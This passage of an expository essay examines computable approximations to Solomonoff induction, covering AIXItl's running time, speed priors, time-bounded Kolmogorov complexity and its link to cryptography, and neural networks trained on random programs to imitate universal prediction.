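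All of this measures speed by the amount of data. The theorem does not account for the computing time each forecast takes, and its formula uses the exact value of *M* at every step. In the toy example, the estimate for a single symbol remains wrong for a billion computing steps, during which no new data arrives. A forecaster who allowed only 20 steps would use 2/3 instead of 2/7, and the theorem gives no guarantee for forecasts made that way.

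Solomonoff induction needs little data to converge, and a program can approximate it given unlimited computing time. These facts don't imply that the approximation converges quickly, because needing little data doesn't limit how much computing time the program needs.

Readers can easily pick up this mistake from papers that don't contain it. Leike and Hutter write in the introduction to their AIXI paper that "convergence is extremely fast", and immediately explain that they are counting prediction errors. Soon afterwards they require an ideal agent to be limit computable, which means converging as computing time grows, but at no particular speed. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, likewise calls rapid convergence to correct probabilities a most important feature of the method. Some pages later, Solomonoff writes that we will get as little error as possible "if we spend enough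 time searching". The time needed may exceed any limit a program could calculate.

Part of the theorem carries over to programs that people can run. A computable mixture over a smaller class of hypotheses has a similar bound for every hypothesis in the class, but not for hypotheses outside it. Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's total logarithmic penalty on any sequence exceeds that of a given member by at most the negative logarithm of the member's starting weight. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−30), the extra penalty never exceeds 30 bits. The suffix trees of MC-AIXI-CTW have a guarantee of this kind, and the program can compute the forecasts that the guarantee covers.

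### Solomonoff's defence

Solomonoff accepted that nobody can know how close an approximation is to the exact prior. One example in the 2009 chapter is a loop that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one, until the number is 4 or less. The loop had ended for every starting value up to more than sixty million, but no one was certain that it always would. Any search through all possible models has to handle loops like this without waiting indefinitely for each one to end.

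Solomonoff replies that the distance from the exact prior "is rarely needed for practical induction". A forecaster needs to know how well the current approximation will predict new data, and can estimate this by cross-validation, which means fitting models to part of the data and testing them on the rest. The forecaster also needs a good way to search for models and a quick way to compare them.

To compare models, Solomonoff adds two code lengths, one for the model and one for the data, as the Minimum Description Length principle does. Suppose one model takes 100 bits and encodes the data in 400, while another takes 150 bits and encodes it in 300. The totals are 500 and 450, so the second model gets 2^50 times as much weight. When a deadline is near, the forecaster uses the set of models with the greatest total weight that the search has found.

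This is a good answer to the claim that an uncomputable prior must be useless. People judge forecasts by what happens, and a forecast closer to *M* is not always better. If the next symbol in the toy example were 1, the premature estimate of 2/3 would have been better than the exact value of 2/7.

But the defence also makes *M* less important than it seems. Cross-validation works the same way for a suffix tree, a neural network or a rule of thumb, so if held-out error is what matters, converging to the Solomonoff prior is no additional reason to prefer a method. Cross-validation is also reliable only to the extent that new data resembles the old.

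Solomonoff's 2009 chapter describes uncomputability as a desirable feature, because only an uncomputable method can find every regularity and approximations to it will eventually reduce error as far as possible. Sterkenburg objects that a forecaster cannot search forever before each prediction and needs a rule for when to stop. If a program can carry out the rule, the search and the rule together form a computable predictor, which will keep predicting some computable sequence badly. If no program can carry out the rule, the forecaster cannot actually use the approximation.

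Solomonoff's summaries in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* differ on how much uncomputability matters in practice. In a 2003 entry, he writes that it "imposes no limitation at all" on practical prediction. In a 1997 entry, he gives the practical method a separate name, Resource Bounded Probability, and acknowledges that some of its properties are "quite different" from those of the ideal. The 1997 wording is more accurate, since the practical method lacks the ideal's guarantee of finding every computable regularity.

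### Neth's dilemma

Because of that loss, two defences of the prior conflict. The first is that the choice of universal machine hardly matters in the long run, and the second is that computable approximations can stand in for the exact prior. Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Sven Neth set out this dilemma in 2023.

The first defence works for exact priors. Two universal machines can produce probabilities for a given string that differ by any factor, but their forecasts almost certainly converge as data accumulates. This follows from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, because dominance ensures that anything with positive probability under one prior also has positive probability under the other. However, Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

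The theorem may not apply to computable approximations, because every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, such as the one Putnam's construction produces against it. Let *p* and *q* be two computable approximations, and let *D* be such a sequence for *q*. *p* can still give *D* a positive probability. In that case, as the data follows *D* for longer, the probability *p* gives to it continuing to do so forever approaches one, while the probability *q* gives stays at zero.

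The flashing light that suffix trees fail to predict is a less contrived example. A computable mixture that contains the rule for powers of two soon predicts every flash, so it disagrees with a mixture of suffix trees at every flash after that.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out exactly the same sequences would restore long-run agreement, but there would then be some computable sequences that none of them could ever learn. Relying on these approximations would mean assuming that the world does not produce those sequences, whereas the Solomonoff prior was attractive because it seemed to need no assumption beyond computability.

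One could also treat the exact prior as one's real opinion and the approximation as a rough calculation of it. This avoids the dilemma if a person or a machine can hold an opinion that no program can compute. But it is hard to say what would make such an opinion the agent's own, since two agents with different uncomputable priors could run the same approximation and make all the same forecasts.

A more promising reply is that nobody has to stay with one approximation, because faster computers allow longer searches. For a fixed set of data, two ever-improving approximations of the same prior converge to the same forecast as computing time goes to infinity. Forecasts from exact priors on different machines almost certainly converge as the data grows, but this result assumes infinite computing time for every symbol. For a real forecaster, data and computing time grow together. If a program sets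 the search time for each new symbol, the predictor is computable, even if that time doubles every day, so Neth's argument applies to it.

Solomonoff could answer this dilemma in a way that many defenders of the prior cannot. The 2009 chapter presents the dependence on a reference machine as useful, because statisticians put in their prior knowledge by choosing the machine, though it says this dependence had for some time seemed a serious flaw. In a 2003 abstract, Solomonoff adds that good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each field of problems. Someone who accepts this does not need different approximations to agree in the long run, so the dilemma is mainly a problem for those who present the prior as objective.

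### How much guidance the ideal gives

In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) considers whether a different level of the arithmetical hierarchy could rescue the idea of a universal predictor, and concludes that "Putnam's argument stands". The proposal is to treat the hypotheses in Solomonoff's mixture as rival predictors and look for one that does nearly as well as any of them on every sequence. The Solomonoff prior succeeds among lower semicomputable distributions over whole strings. But a predictor has to forecast the next symbol, and the Solomonoff prior's forecasts are only limit computable. If we admit all limit computable predictors as rivals, none of them is universal, because for each one there is a limit computable sequence that it never learns. The same construction works at every higher level.

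Sterkenburg also considers a weaker kind of universality. For every computable pattern, some computable Bayesian mixture learns it, namely any that includes it as a hypothesis. Bayesian learning is therefore a universal recipe, although no computable mixture made with it is a universal learner. This describes scientific practice fairly well, since scientists often add a hypothesis only after someone has thought of it. The recipe does not provide the hypotheses, though, and no program can list all the computable hypotheses and only those.

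In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg is more sceptical about the advice to get as close as possible to the Solomonoff prior, calling it "exceedingly weak" because it does not specify which universal machine to use or which approximations do better in the short term. The advice is also too easy to satisfy. For any computable predictor, good or bad, one can design a universal machine that gives it a one-bit code and every other predictor a code of at least 1,000 bits. An approximation that considers only codes shorter than 1,000 bits then consists of that one predictor, so by this standard every existing forecasting program already approximates Solomonoff induction.

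Sterkenburg recommends asking what assumptions a learning method makes and what kind of data suits them. This is better advice for someone choosing a method, but some claims of approximation can still be informative. The trick with the specially designed machine depends on choosing the machine after seeing the predictor. If researchers fix an ordinary machine and a time limit in advance, they can calculate its forecasts and measure how far another predictor departs from them. The predictor could turn out to be far from these forecasts, so finding that it is close is informative. However, the distance between the time-limited forecasts and *M* remains unknown.

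## AIXItl and speed priors, which are computable but too slow to run

Nobody can calculate in advance how long an approximation of the Solomonoff prior must run to reach a given accuracy. Some variants of AIXI and the prior avoid this problem because they are computable (Δ1) and have known upper bounds on their running times. Those bounds are so large that the methods are usable only on toy problems.

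### How AIXItl chooses an action

Hutter described AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper that introduced AIXI. AIXItl searches through policies, which can use any method to choose their actions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter considers and rejects another design, which keeps AIXI's formula but mixes only environments whose programs have at most *l* bits and run for at most *t* steps. That agent would still have to search every possible future. In chess, it would be guaranteed to match only players that also search exhaustively, and they play very poorly if they have to move in a reasonable time.

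The difficulty is finding out which policy is best. The natural measure is the reward that AIXI's mixture ξ predicts for a policy, but that number is uncomputable. Each candidate program therefore has to output two things in every cycle: an action and an estimate of its own future reward. A useless program could print an enormous estimate, so AIXItl admits a program only if there is a formal proof that its estimates are never too high in any situation. The algorithm works as follows:

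1. Before the first cycle, go through every string of *l*_P bits, check whether it is a valid proof of this kind, and keep the program it is about.
2. Discard programs longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most *t* steps. If a program doesn't finish, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate, observe the result and return to step 3.

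Suitable programs exist because a program can approach the best expected reward from below. If it stops after a fixed number of steps and prints the total so far, it is easy to prove that this estimate is not too high. Longer runs give better estimates, so Hutter expects AIXItl to approach AIXI "in some sense" as all three limits grow. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that proving convergence also depends on the strength of the proof system.

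Hutter's optimality theorem covers every program that meets the limits on length and time and has a validity proof of at most *l*_P bits. In every situation, the estimate behind AIXItl's action is at least as high as the estimate from any of these programs. The theorem compares provable estimates rather than the rewards agents earn. Suppose a chess program wins nine games in ten, but its highest provable estimate is 0.2. AIXItl would prefer a weaker program with a provable estimate of 0.3. This is a serious limitation because many good programs, including most trained neural networks, have no useful proof of how well they will do.

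Another limitation Hutter mentions is that AIXItl may switch programs in any cycle, so a program has to be able to continue what another one started. Similarly, a chess player who takes over someone else's game may not understand the plan behind the position.

### Forty thousand years per action

AIXItl's computing time per cycle is on the order of *t* · 2^*l*. If *l* is 100, there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, candidates of exactly that length. A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 40,000 years per action to spend one operation on each. If each candidate ran for a million steps, one action would take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe.

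Each cycle could actually take less time, because AIXItl runs only programs that have passed the proof test, and perhaps few do. But the proof search takes on the order of *l*_P² · 2^(*l*_P) steps, and Hutter expects *l*_P to be much larger than *l*. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the search takes about 10^307 steps before the agent can first act.

A limit of 100 bits is also far too low for a useful policy. It is about enough to store twelve letters of text, or a map of a ten-by-ten maze that marks each square as open or blocked. Even a one-kilobyte program, tiny by ordinary standards, has about 8,000 bits, and there are around 10^2,408 programs of that length. A neural network with a billion 8-bit weights takes up eight billion bits. Every extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so a computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more bits in the same time.

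Some short programs are very capable if they have unlimited time. AIXItl's own code is short, because its length grows only with the logarithms of the three limits. But each candidate has to choose an action within *t* steps, and a program that fast often has to store information that a slower one could compute. For example, a short program can play any chess ending perfectly by exhaustive search, but a fast one needs a large table or good rules of thumb.

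Hutter writes that a direct implementation of AIXItl is possible for toy environments at best, and he expects it to be very hard to remove the factor 2^*l* from its computation time and still have a universal agent. He also argues that reducing the problem of AI to computational questions is a nontrivial achievement. That is fair as a claim about theory, but the remaining computational questions include nearly everything an engineer needs to solve. Logical induction, a computable method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, is likewise far too slow to run.

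### Penalizing slow programs

AIXItl ignores a program's output if the program exceeds its time limit. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, has no fixed cut-off and instead gives programs less weight the longer they take. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse Schmidhuber's prior and introduce a simpler variant:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

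This formula differs from the Solomonoff prior only in that it divides the weight of each program *p* that prints *x* by *t*(*p*, *x*), the number of steps *p* takes to print *x*.

In the earlier example with three programs, the one that predicted 1 had weight 1/4 and finished at step 5. Of the two that predicted 0, one had weight 1/8 and finished at step 20, and the other had weight 1/2 and finished at step one billion. Dividing each weight by the program's running time gives 0.05, 0.00625 and 0.0000000005, so the slowest program has almost no effect on the prediction. The probability that the next symbol is 1 becomes about 0.89, compared with 2/7 under the exact Solomonoff prior.

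A forecaster can also tell when this estimate is accurate. After 1,000 steps, the unfinished programs can add at most 0.000625 to the total, so the probability of a 1 must lie between 0.879 and 0.890. With the Solomonoff prior, the possible range at the same point was still 1/4 to 7/8. The speed prior is computable because the amount that unfinished programs can add shrinks as the forecaster runs more steps.

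However, the remainder has to be small compared with the probability of the data, which for some strings of *n* bits is at most 2^(−*n*). The calculation may therefore have to follow programs for about 2^*n* steps. A program can read up to one new bit of input per step, so there can be as many as 2^(2^*n*) possible inputs. Filan and colleagues prove that doubly exponential time is enough to compute *S*_Kt to any fixed relative accuracy. For some 100-bit strings, their method would take a number of steps with more than 10^29 digits.

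Schmidhuber's original prior, *S*_Fast, penalizes length twice by replacing 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) in the formula with 2^(−2ℓ(*p*)), up to a constant factor. Long programs then contribute so little that exponential time is enough, but for a typical 100-bit string that is still about 6 × 10^62 steps.

### The guarantee that speed priors give up

Solomonoff induction learns any computable probability law. The guarantees for speed priors cover only laws that a program can calculate efficiently, which here means in polynomial time. The number of steps must grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data, such as *n*² or *n*³. For the variant *S*_Kt, Filan and colleagues prove that

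$$L_n(S_{Kt})-L_n(\mu)\;\le\;2D_n+2\sqrt{L_n(\mu)\,D_n},\qquad D_n=O(\log n)$$

Here *L*ₙ is the expected total loss over the first *n* predictions, where each loss is at most 1, and μ is the true law. If the data contain no randomness, a forecaster who knows μ makes no errors, and the speed prior makes at most on the order of log *n* errors. That bound only doubles between the millionth symbol and the trillionth. If the data are random, the speed prior's extra loss compared with that forecaster is at most of the order of √(*n* log *n*), so the extra loss per symbol becomes negligible as *n* grows.

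| Prior | Sequences it is sure to learn | Errors in *n* symbols without randomness | Random data | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's *M* | All computable ones | At most a fixed number | Covered by the guarantee | Uncomputable |
| *S*_Kt | Those computable in polynomial time | Order of log *n* | Covered if a program can estimate the law in polynomial time | At most doubly exponential |
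| *S*_Fast | Those computable in polynomial time | Order of log *n* | No useful bound known | At most exponential |

The speed priors may fail on a sequence whose *n*th symbol takes about 2^*n* steps to calculate. The sequence's program loses weight so quickly that its guaranteed share of the prior is no larger than that of a coin flip model. Such sequences probably matter little to most forecasters, so the loss of generality is mild compared with the gain in computability, but the method is still too slow to use.

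Filan and colleagues also prove that no program can compute either speed prior in polynomial time, even approximately. They adapt Putnam's argument to polynomial-time programs. If an efficient program could approximate the prior, another efficient program could use it to generate a sequence on which a predictor based on the prior was always wrong. This would contradict the theorem, which limits the predictor's errors on such a sequence to the order of log *n*. A method that learns every polynomial-time sequence therefore cannot itself run in polynomial time.

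If a polynomial-time program generates the sequence, however, a computer can calculate *S*_Fast along that sequence in polynomial time. The running time in the proof is proportional to 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the generating program in bits. This factor is about a trillion for a 20-bit program and about 10^60 for a 100-bit program, which can make the calculation far too slow even though it takes polynomial time.

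Predictors can be fast if, like MC-AIXI-CTW, they give up universality. In 1989, Vladimir Vovk showed that if we fix in advance a polynomial time limit and a limit on how much of its description a law may use, some polynomial-time method can learn every law within those limits. It may fail on laws that take slightly longer to calculate. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) replaces Kolmogorov complexity with measures that a program can calculate quickly. One is the size of a file after LZ77 compression, which stores repeated passages as references to earlier copies. The resulting predictors run in polynomial time, have proven limits on their mistakes and work well on highly repetitive sequences. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) extends the approach to more measures.

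### Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string, *K*^*t*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps. It is computable, unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, because a computer can try every program in order of length and stop each one after *t* steps. For a 100-bit string with no short description, this again means trying about 10^30 programs.

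Nobody knows whether there is an efficient shortcut. The arithmetical hierarchy cannot be used to answer this, because it puts an efficient method and an exhaustive search at the same level, Δ1. The question belongs to computational complexity theory, which studies how running time grows with input size. The branch of that theory that studies problems about the complexity of strings and other objects is called meta-complexity.

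We can easily check a proposed program by running it for *t* steps and seeing whether it prints *x*. Deciding whether a short enough program exists is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. If P equals NP, a computer can also solve all such problems in polynomial time, so it can find the shortest fast program efficiently. *The program is still there* (2026) gives an algorithm for this, which first determines the smallest possible length and then finds the program one bit at a time.

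Efficient prediction requires less than this. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) proved that if an efficient randomized program can roughly estimate complexity, then another efficient program can predict any sequence that a short, fast, randomized program generates. Given a string *x* of *n* bits, the estimate must usually be at least *K*(*x*) and at most *K*^*t*(*x*) + *O*(log *n*). *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains the result and its proof.

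Suppose a program of *s* bits generates the sequence in *t* steps. If the sequence is long enough, the predictor's forecasts are within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions. The predictor runs in time polynomial in *s*, *t*, the length of the data, 1/ε and 1/δ.

The theorem requires much more data than Solomonoff induction does. For sequences of single bits, the required length is on the order of *s*/(ε⁶δ⁵), ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with *s*/(ε²δ) when computing time is unlimited. If *s* is 100 and both ε and δ are 0.1, these expressions give 10^13 and 10^5 symbols. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

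The obvious method, conditioning a time-limited version of the Solomonoff prior on the whole history, can take time exponential in the history's computational depth. This depth is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the history when the description also has to be fast. For some sequences it is on the order of *s*, which makes the method too slow.

Hirahara and Nanashima's algorithm divides the history into blocks. Candidate programs can read the earlier blocks as free advice, so they only need to account for the symbols of the current block. The total depth is at most on the order of *s* bits and the sequence is much longer, so most blocks add only about log *t* bits of new depth. For those blocks, a running time exponential in the new depth is polynomial in *t*.

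### The conflict with cryptography

The theorem's assumption is probably false, because it contradicts the foundations of modern cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. The generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips.

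Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits. The seed and the generator's code are a short, fast description of the output. Solomonoff induction would make at most about a thousand errors, plus a number that depends on the length of the code. An efficient predictor that did noticeably better than chance would break the generator, because it would distinguish the output from coin flips.

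An efficient search for the description fails too. *The program is still there* proves that if one-way functions exist, then for long enough strings of this kind, an efficient algorithm has almost no chance of finding a fast program for the string, even one half its length. In this example, that would be 500,000 bits, although a fast program of little more than 1,000 bits exists.

Hutter makes a similar point about encrypted messages. AIXI needs very little data to learn to decrypt them, because the rule "find the prime factors of the public key" is short. AIXItl could learn this too, but no practical setup time would be long enough to find the factors.

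In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that the connection runs in both directions. As *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) states their theorem, one-way functions exist exactly when computing *K*^*t* is mildly hard on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gives a wrong answer for at least a modest share of random strings. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) studied the opposite case, a world without one-way functions, and called it "a wonderland for machine learning" because a single general method of extrapolation could solve many learning problems efficiently.

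Conditioning the time-limited Solomonoff prior on data is harder than sampling from it. To draw a random string, we only need to feed random bits to a universal machine and stop it after *t* steps. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) bases a learning method on approximate samples of this kind to avoid calculating the probabilities. Roughly speaking, an efficient program can calculate them only if one-way functions do not exist.

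Newer results have not settled whether efficient universal prediction is possible. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a standard type of logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables takes time exponential in *n*. But an algorithm that took 2^(√*n*) steps would refute the hypothesis and still need about 10^30 steps for 10,000 variables. One-way functions could also exist even if the hypothesis were false. In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues wrote that we still do not know whether hard problems stay hard on typical inputs or whether they can support secure cryptography. Even a proof that P equals NP might not lead to a practical predictor, because the polynomial bounding the running time could be enormous.

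Goldberg and colleagues also show that secure cryptography rules out much weaker kinds of learning. An algorithm would break one-way functions if it could predict an unknown circuit's output even slightly better than chance, on average, for every efficient way of generating circuits and inputs. They see no conflict between this result and the success of machine learning in practice. Trained models exploit regularities in natural data, and nobody has shown that they can learn everything an efficient program might generate.

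## Neural networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction

AIXItl and the speed priors are slow because they search through programs. A neural network can do most of its computing in advance, during training, when an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to better predict millions of example sequences. After training, each prediction takes a fixed number of steps. If the examples come from a wide enough range of programs, the network might predict roughly as Solomonoff induction would, without searching through programs.

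### Why log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. We draw a coin and flip it many times. A network predicts each flip from the earlier ones, without being told which kind of coin we drew. We repeat this with new draws. The network's log loss on a flip is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

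Before the first flip, the forecast with the lowest average loss is 50% heads. After one head, there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads, so the best forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two heads, the best forecast is 89%. A Bayesian mixture over the two kinds of coin makes the same forecasts. Training for low log loss therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian updating, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. The weights stay fixed after training, and the forecasts change only because the network reads more of the sequence.

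The same reasoning works for any collection of sources. If training picks source ν with probability *w*_ν, the training sequences follow the mixture ξ, which is the sum of all the sources weighted by *w*_ν. The average log loss of a predictor ρ over *n* symbols is then

$$\mathcal{L}_n(\rho)=H(\xi_{1:n})+D^{n}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

*H* is the entropy of the mixture, a loss that no predictor can avoid. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from forecasting with ρ instead of ξ. It is never negative and is zero only if ρ agrees with ξ on every sequence that can occur.

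*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews this argument and says that a trained network matches the mixture only if the network can represent it and training finds the right weights. Suwandi gives a simple case where the first condition fails. A source produces one random bit and then repeats it. A network that can no longer access the first bit when it predicts the second loses a full bit on average, and further training doesn't help. Any network with a limited context window has this problem when the information it needs lies outside the window.

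The argument also assumes an average over everything the sources could produce, but real training uses a finite sample. Sequences outside the sample don't contribute to the training loss, so the network's predictions on them depend on how it generalizes.

### Random programs as training data

If the training sequences come from a universal machine running on random bits, the mixture is the Solomonoff prior, which is easier to sample from than to calculate. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to train neural networks on such samples.

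Grau-Moya and colleagues had to limit program length, running time and output length, because a random program can be arbitrarily long, run forever or print forever. These limits make the mixture computable. The researchers prove that the distribution of the training data converges to the Solomonoff prior, rescaled so that its predictions add up to one, as the three limits and the number of samples go to infinity. A network would converge too if it had enough capacity and its training always found the best weights, but they call these assumptions unrealistic. As with the approximation from below, the proof gives no rate of convergence.

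The programs are written in BrainPhoque, a variant of a minimal programming language from 1993. It has seven instructions, which move left or right along a memory tape, add or subtract one in the current cell, open or close a loop, and print the current cell. The generator picks each instruction at random when the program first reaches it, so it generates only code that runs. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

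Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences. Most were monotonous, since only about one random program in 5,000 produced an irregular pattern, so each network's training data would have included about 13,000 irregular sequences. They later built a sampler that chooses each instruction based on the previous two, which raised the share of irregular outputs from 0.02% to 2.5%, but they did not retrain the reported networks on its output. They also prove that changing the probabilities of programs in this way keeps the prior universal under mild conditions. The change is equivalent to switching to another universal machine.

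They compared five types of network. Four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward: a plain version, one with an added stack, one with an added tape, and the LSTM, which has a more stable memory. The fifth was the Transformer, the standard design for language models, which can use all earlier symbols in its context. They tested each type in three sizes. The recurrent networks ranged from one layer of 16 units to three layers of 128, and the Transformers from two layers to six, all tiny by the standards of language models.

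### How well the networks predicted

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained and tested the networks on three kinds of data, using 6,000 test sequences of each kind. Their main measure was regret, the extra log loss compared with a forecaster who knows the true source.

| Data | Point of comparison | Result on 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix trees up to 24 symbols deep | The exact Bayesian mixture | The largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close |
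| Fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers | The other networks | The largest Transformer was best by a clear margin |
| Random BrainPhoque programs | An upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction | Every type of network did better than the bound, and larger networks generally did best |

The suffix-tree test is the most informative because context tree weighting, the method MC-AIXI-CTW uses, calculates the exact mixture. In the example sequence the researchers plot, the largest Transformer's forecasts overlap almost completely with the exact ones. This is good evidence that training can produce a Bayesian mixture, though one over trees rather than arbitrary programs.

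Nobody can calculate the ideal forecasts for sequences generated by random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound on Solomonoff induction's loss instead. They took the program that generated each sequence, removed redundant instructions and counted log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits for each one left. If 20 instructions remain, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 56 bits on the whole sequence, because that program alone gives the sequence a probability of at least 7^(−20). The networks' loss was below this bound, although they never saw the programs. But many other programs may print the same sequence, so Solomonoff induction's true loss could be far below the bound, which the researchers themselves call loose. The test therefore does not show how close the networks came to the ideal.

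The networks did worse on longer sequences. When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the test sequences to 1,024 symbols, the Transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, the length of their training sequences, and were often ten times worse than those of the other networks. LSTMs did best. Solomonoff induction's total error is bounded even over an infinite future, so its predictions have to improve in the long run, but the Transformers had learned to predict well only up to a particular length.

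Grau-Moya and colleagues also took the networks trained on random programs and tested them on algorithmic tasks and suffix trees. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, with a small gain in accuracy over random guessing, and LSTMs transferred best to the suffix trees. The researchers take this as a sign that random programs contain reusable patterns, but say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

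### The training distribution as a prior

A network trained on one collection of sources has, at best, the prior that the collection implies. In the coin example, an ideally trained network's prior excludes fair coins. After a thousand flips of a fair coin, it would still usually forecast about 90% or 10% heads, depending on which side was ahead. Solomonoff induction would settle near 50%, because its prior includes fair coins.

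*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes limits on prompting, which means choosing the text or symbols that a trained network reads first. For an ideal predictor, a suitable prompt can single out any one source that had positive weight in training, but not a source that had no weight. Prompting usually can't produce a blend of two sources either, even if both were in the training data, because a longer prompt tends to favour one of them.

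Real-world training data has similar limits. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw text, image or audio data, and on combinations of these. They found that a small network could learn to predict several types of data well, but that transfer to types it had not trained on was "generally weak", unlike in large foundation models.

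More data cannot remove the need for a prior either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with an unknown function that takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. We learn that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and want to know where it maps 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. A learner that weights all functions equally therefore learns nothing about where the function maps 0. The same counting argument applies to a learner that tries to infer the right prior from earlier problems. Training on random programs biases a network towards what short and fast programs tend to print, which may or may not suit the data it is later given.

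Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. They prove that another predictor can then outperform Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data.

Solomonoff's theory also lacks a counterpart to training, because it predicts a single sequence, whereas a network learns from a set of separate examples. One could join the examples into one string, but Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that their order might then add misleading information, for instance if someone had sorted them. Young instead puts a prior over universal machines and updates it on each training example. This method's total excess error on a dataset is bounded by the complexity of the source that generated the examples, so the average excess per example tends to zero as the dataset grows.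 This makes it a better idealization of what training is meant to achieve. However, it is still uncomputable, and the bound applies to the number of examples, not to computing time.

### Small errors on average, large errors in rare environments

All these ideals assume that the learner makes the best possible predictions. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, October 2026) works out how much of Solomonoff's guarantee remains when a predictor only approximates those predictions.

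Their ideal is a mixture ξ over every source, or environment, that a program can sample from and that never stops printing. Environment μ has a weight *w*_μ proportional to 2^(−*K*(μ)). A predictor ρ is within η of the mixture if its KL divergence from ξ is at most η bits, which is the total extra log loss over the whole sequence and not an average per symbol. As in Solomonoff's 1978 theorem, the error is the sum of squared differences from the true probabilities, here counted for every possible next symbol. The expected total error in environment μ satisfies

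$$S(\mu,\rho)\;\le\;\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)\;=\;O\!\left(K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}\right)$$

The constant in front is about 1.1. The term *K*(μ) accounts for the error made while identifying the environment, which exact Solomonoff induction makes too. The term η2^(*K*(μ)) accounts for the error added by approximating. Li and Teng prove that nobody can improve this bound by more than a constant factor. For every η above zero, there are infinitely many environments in which some predictor within η of the mixture has an error of this order.

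The picture changes if we average over environments according to their weights. The excess error compared with the exact mixture is then tiny:

$$\mathbf{E}_{\mu\sim w}\bigl[S_n(\mu,\rho)-S_n(\mu,\xi)\bigr]\;\le\;(\ln 2)\,\eta$$

If η = 0.01, which is very accurate for a whole sequence, the penalty is about 10 in an environment with a 10-bit description, about 10,000 at 20 bits and about 10.7 million at 30 bits, ignoring constants. These penalties are compatible with an average excess of at most 0.007 because an environment with a 30-bit description has a weight of only about one billionth, so an error of millions there barely affects the average.

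Li and Teng prove the lower bound with a rare prefix. Consider an environment that always prints a particular irregular string *y* and then zeros forever, and suppose that the mixture gives *y* a probability *q* of about 2^(−30). We build the bad predictor as follows:

1. Copy all the forecasts of the exact mixture.
2. After *y*, replace the next *N* forecasts along the run of zeros with 50% for each symbol.
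3. Choose *N* as large as the budget allows. Each replaced forecast costs at most one bit, and a sequence from the mixture reaches it with a probability of at most *q*, so the total cost is at most *Nq*. With η = 0.01, *N* can be 10.7 million.

In the chosen environment, *y* always appears, so the predictor makes all 10.7 million bad forecasts. Each adds ½ to the total, which comes to about 5.4 million.

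The construction requires environments whose prefix has a probability about as low as the environment's weight. Li and Teng find them among strings that consist of *m* ones, a zero and then *m* arbitrary bits. Because none of these strings is a prefix of another, they can show that the mixture's probability for such a string *y* is at most a constant times 2^(−*K*(*y*)). For every *m*, at least one of the strings has a complexity of *m* or more, so there are infinitely many bad environments.

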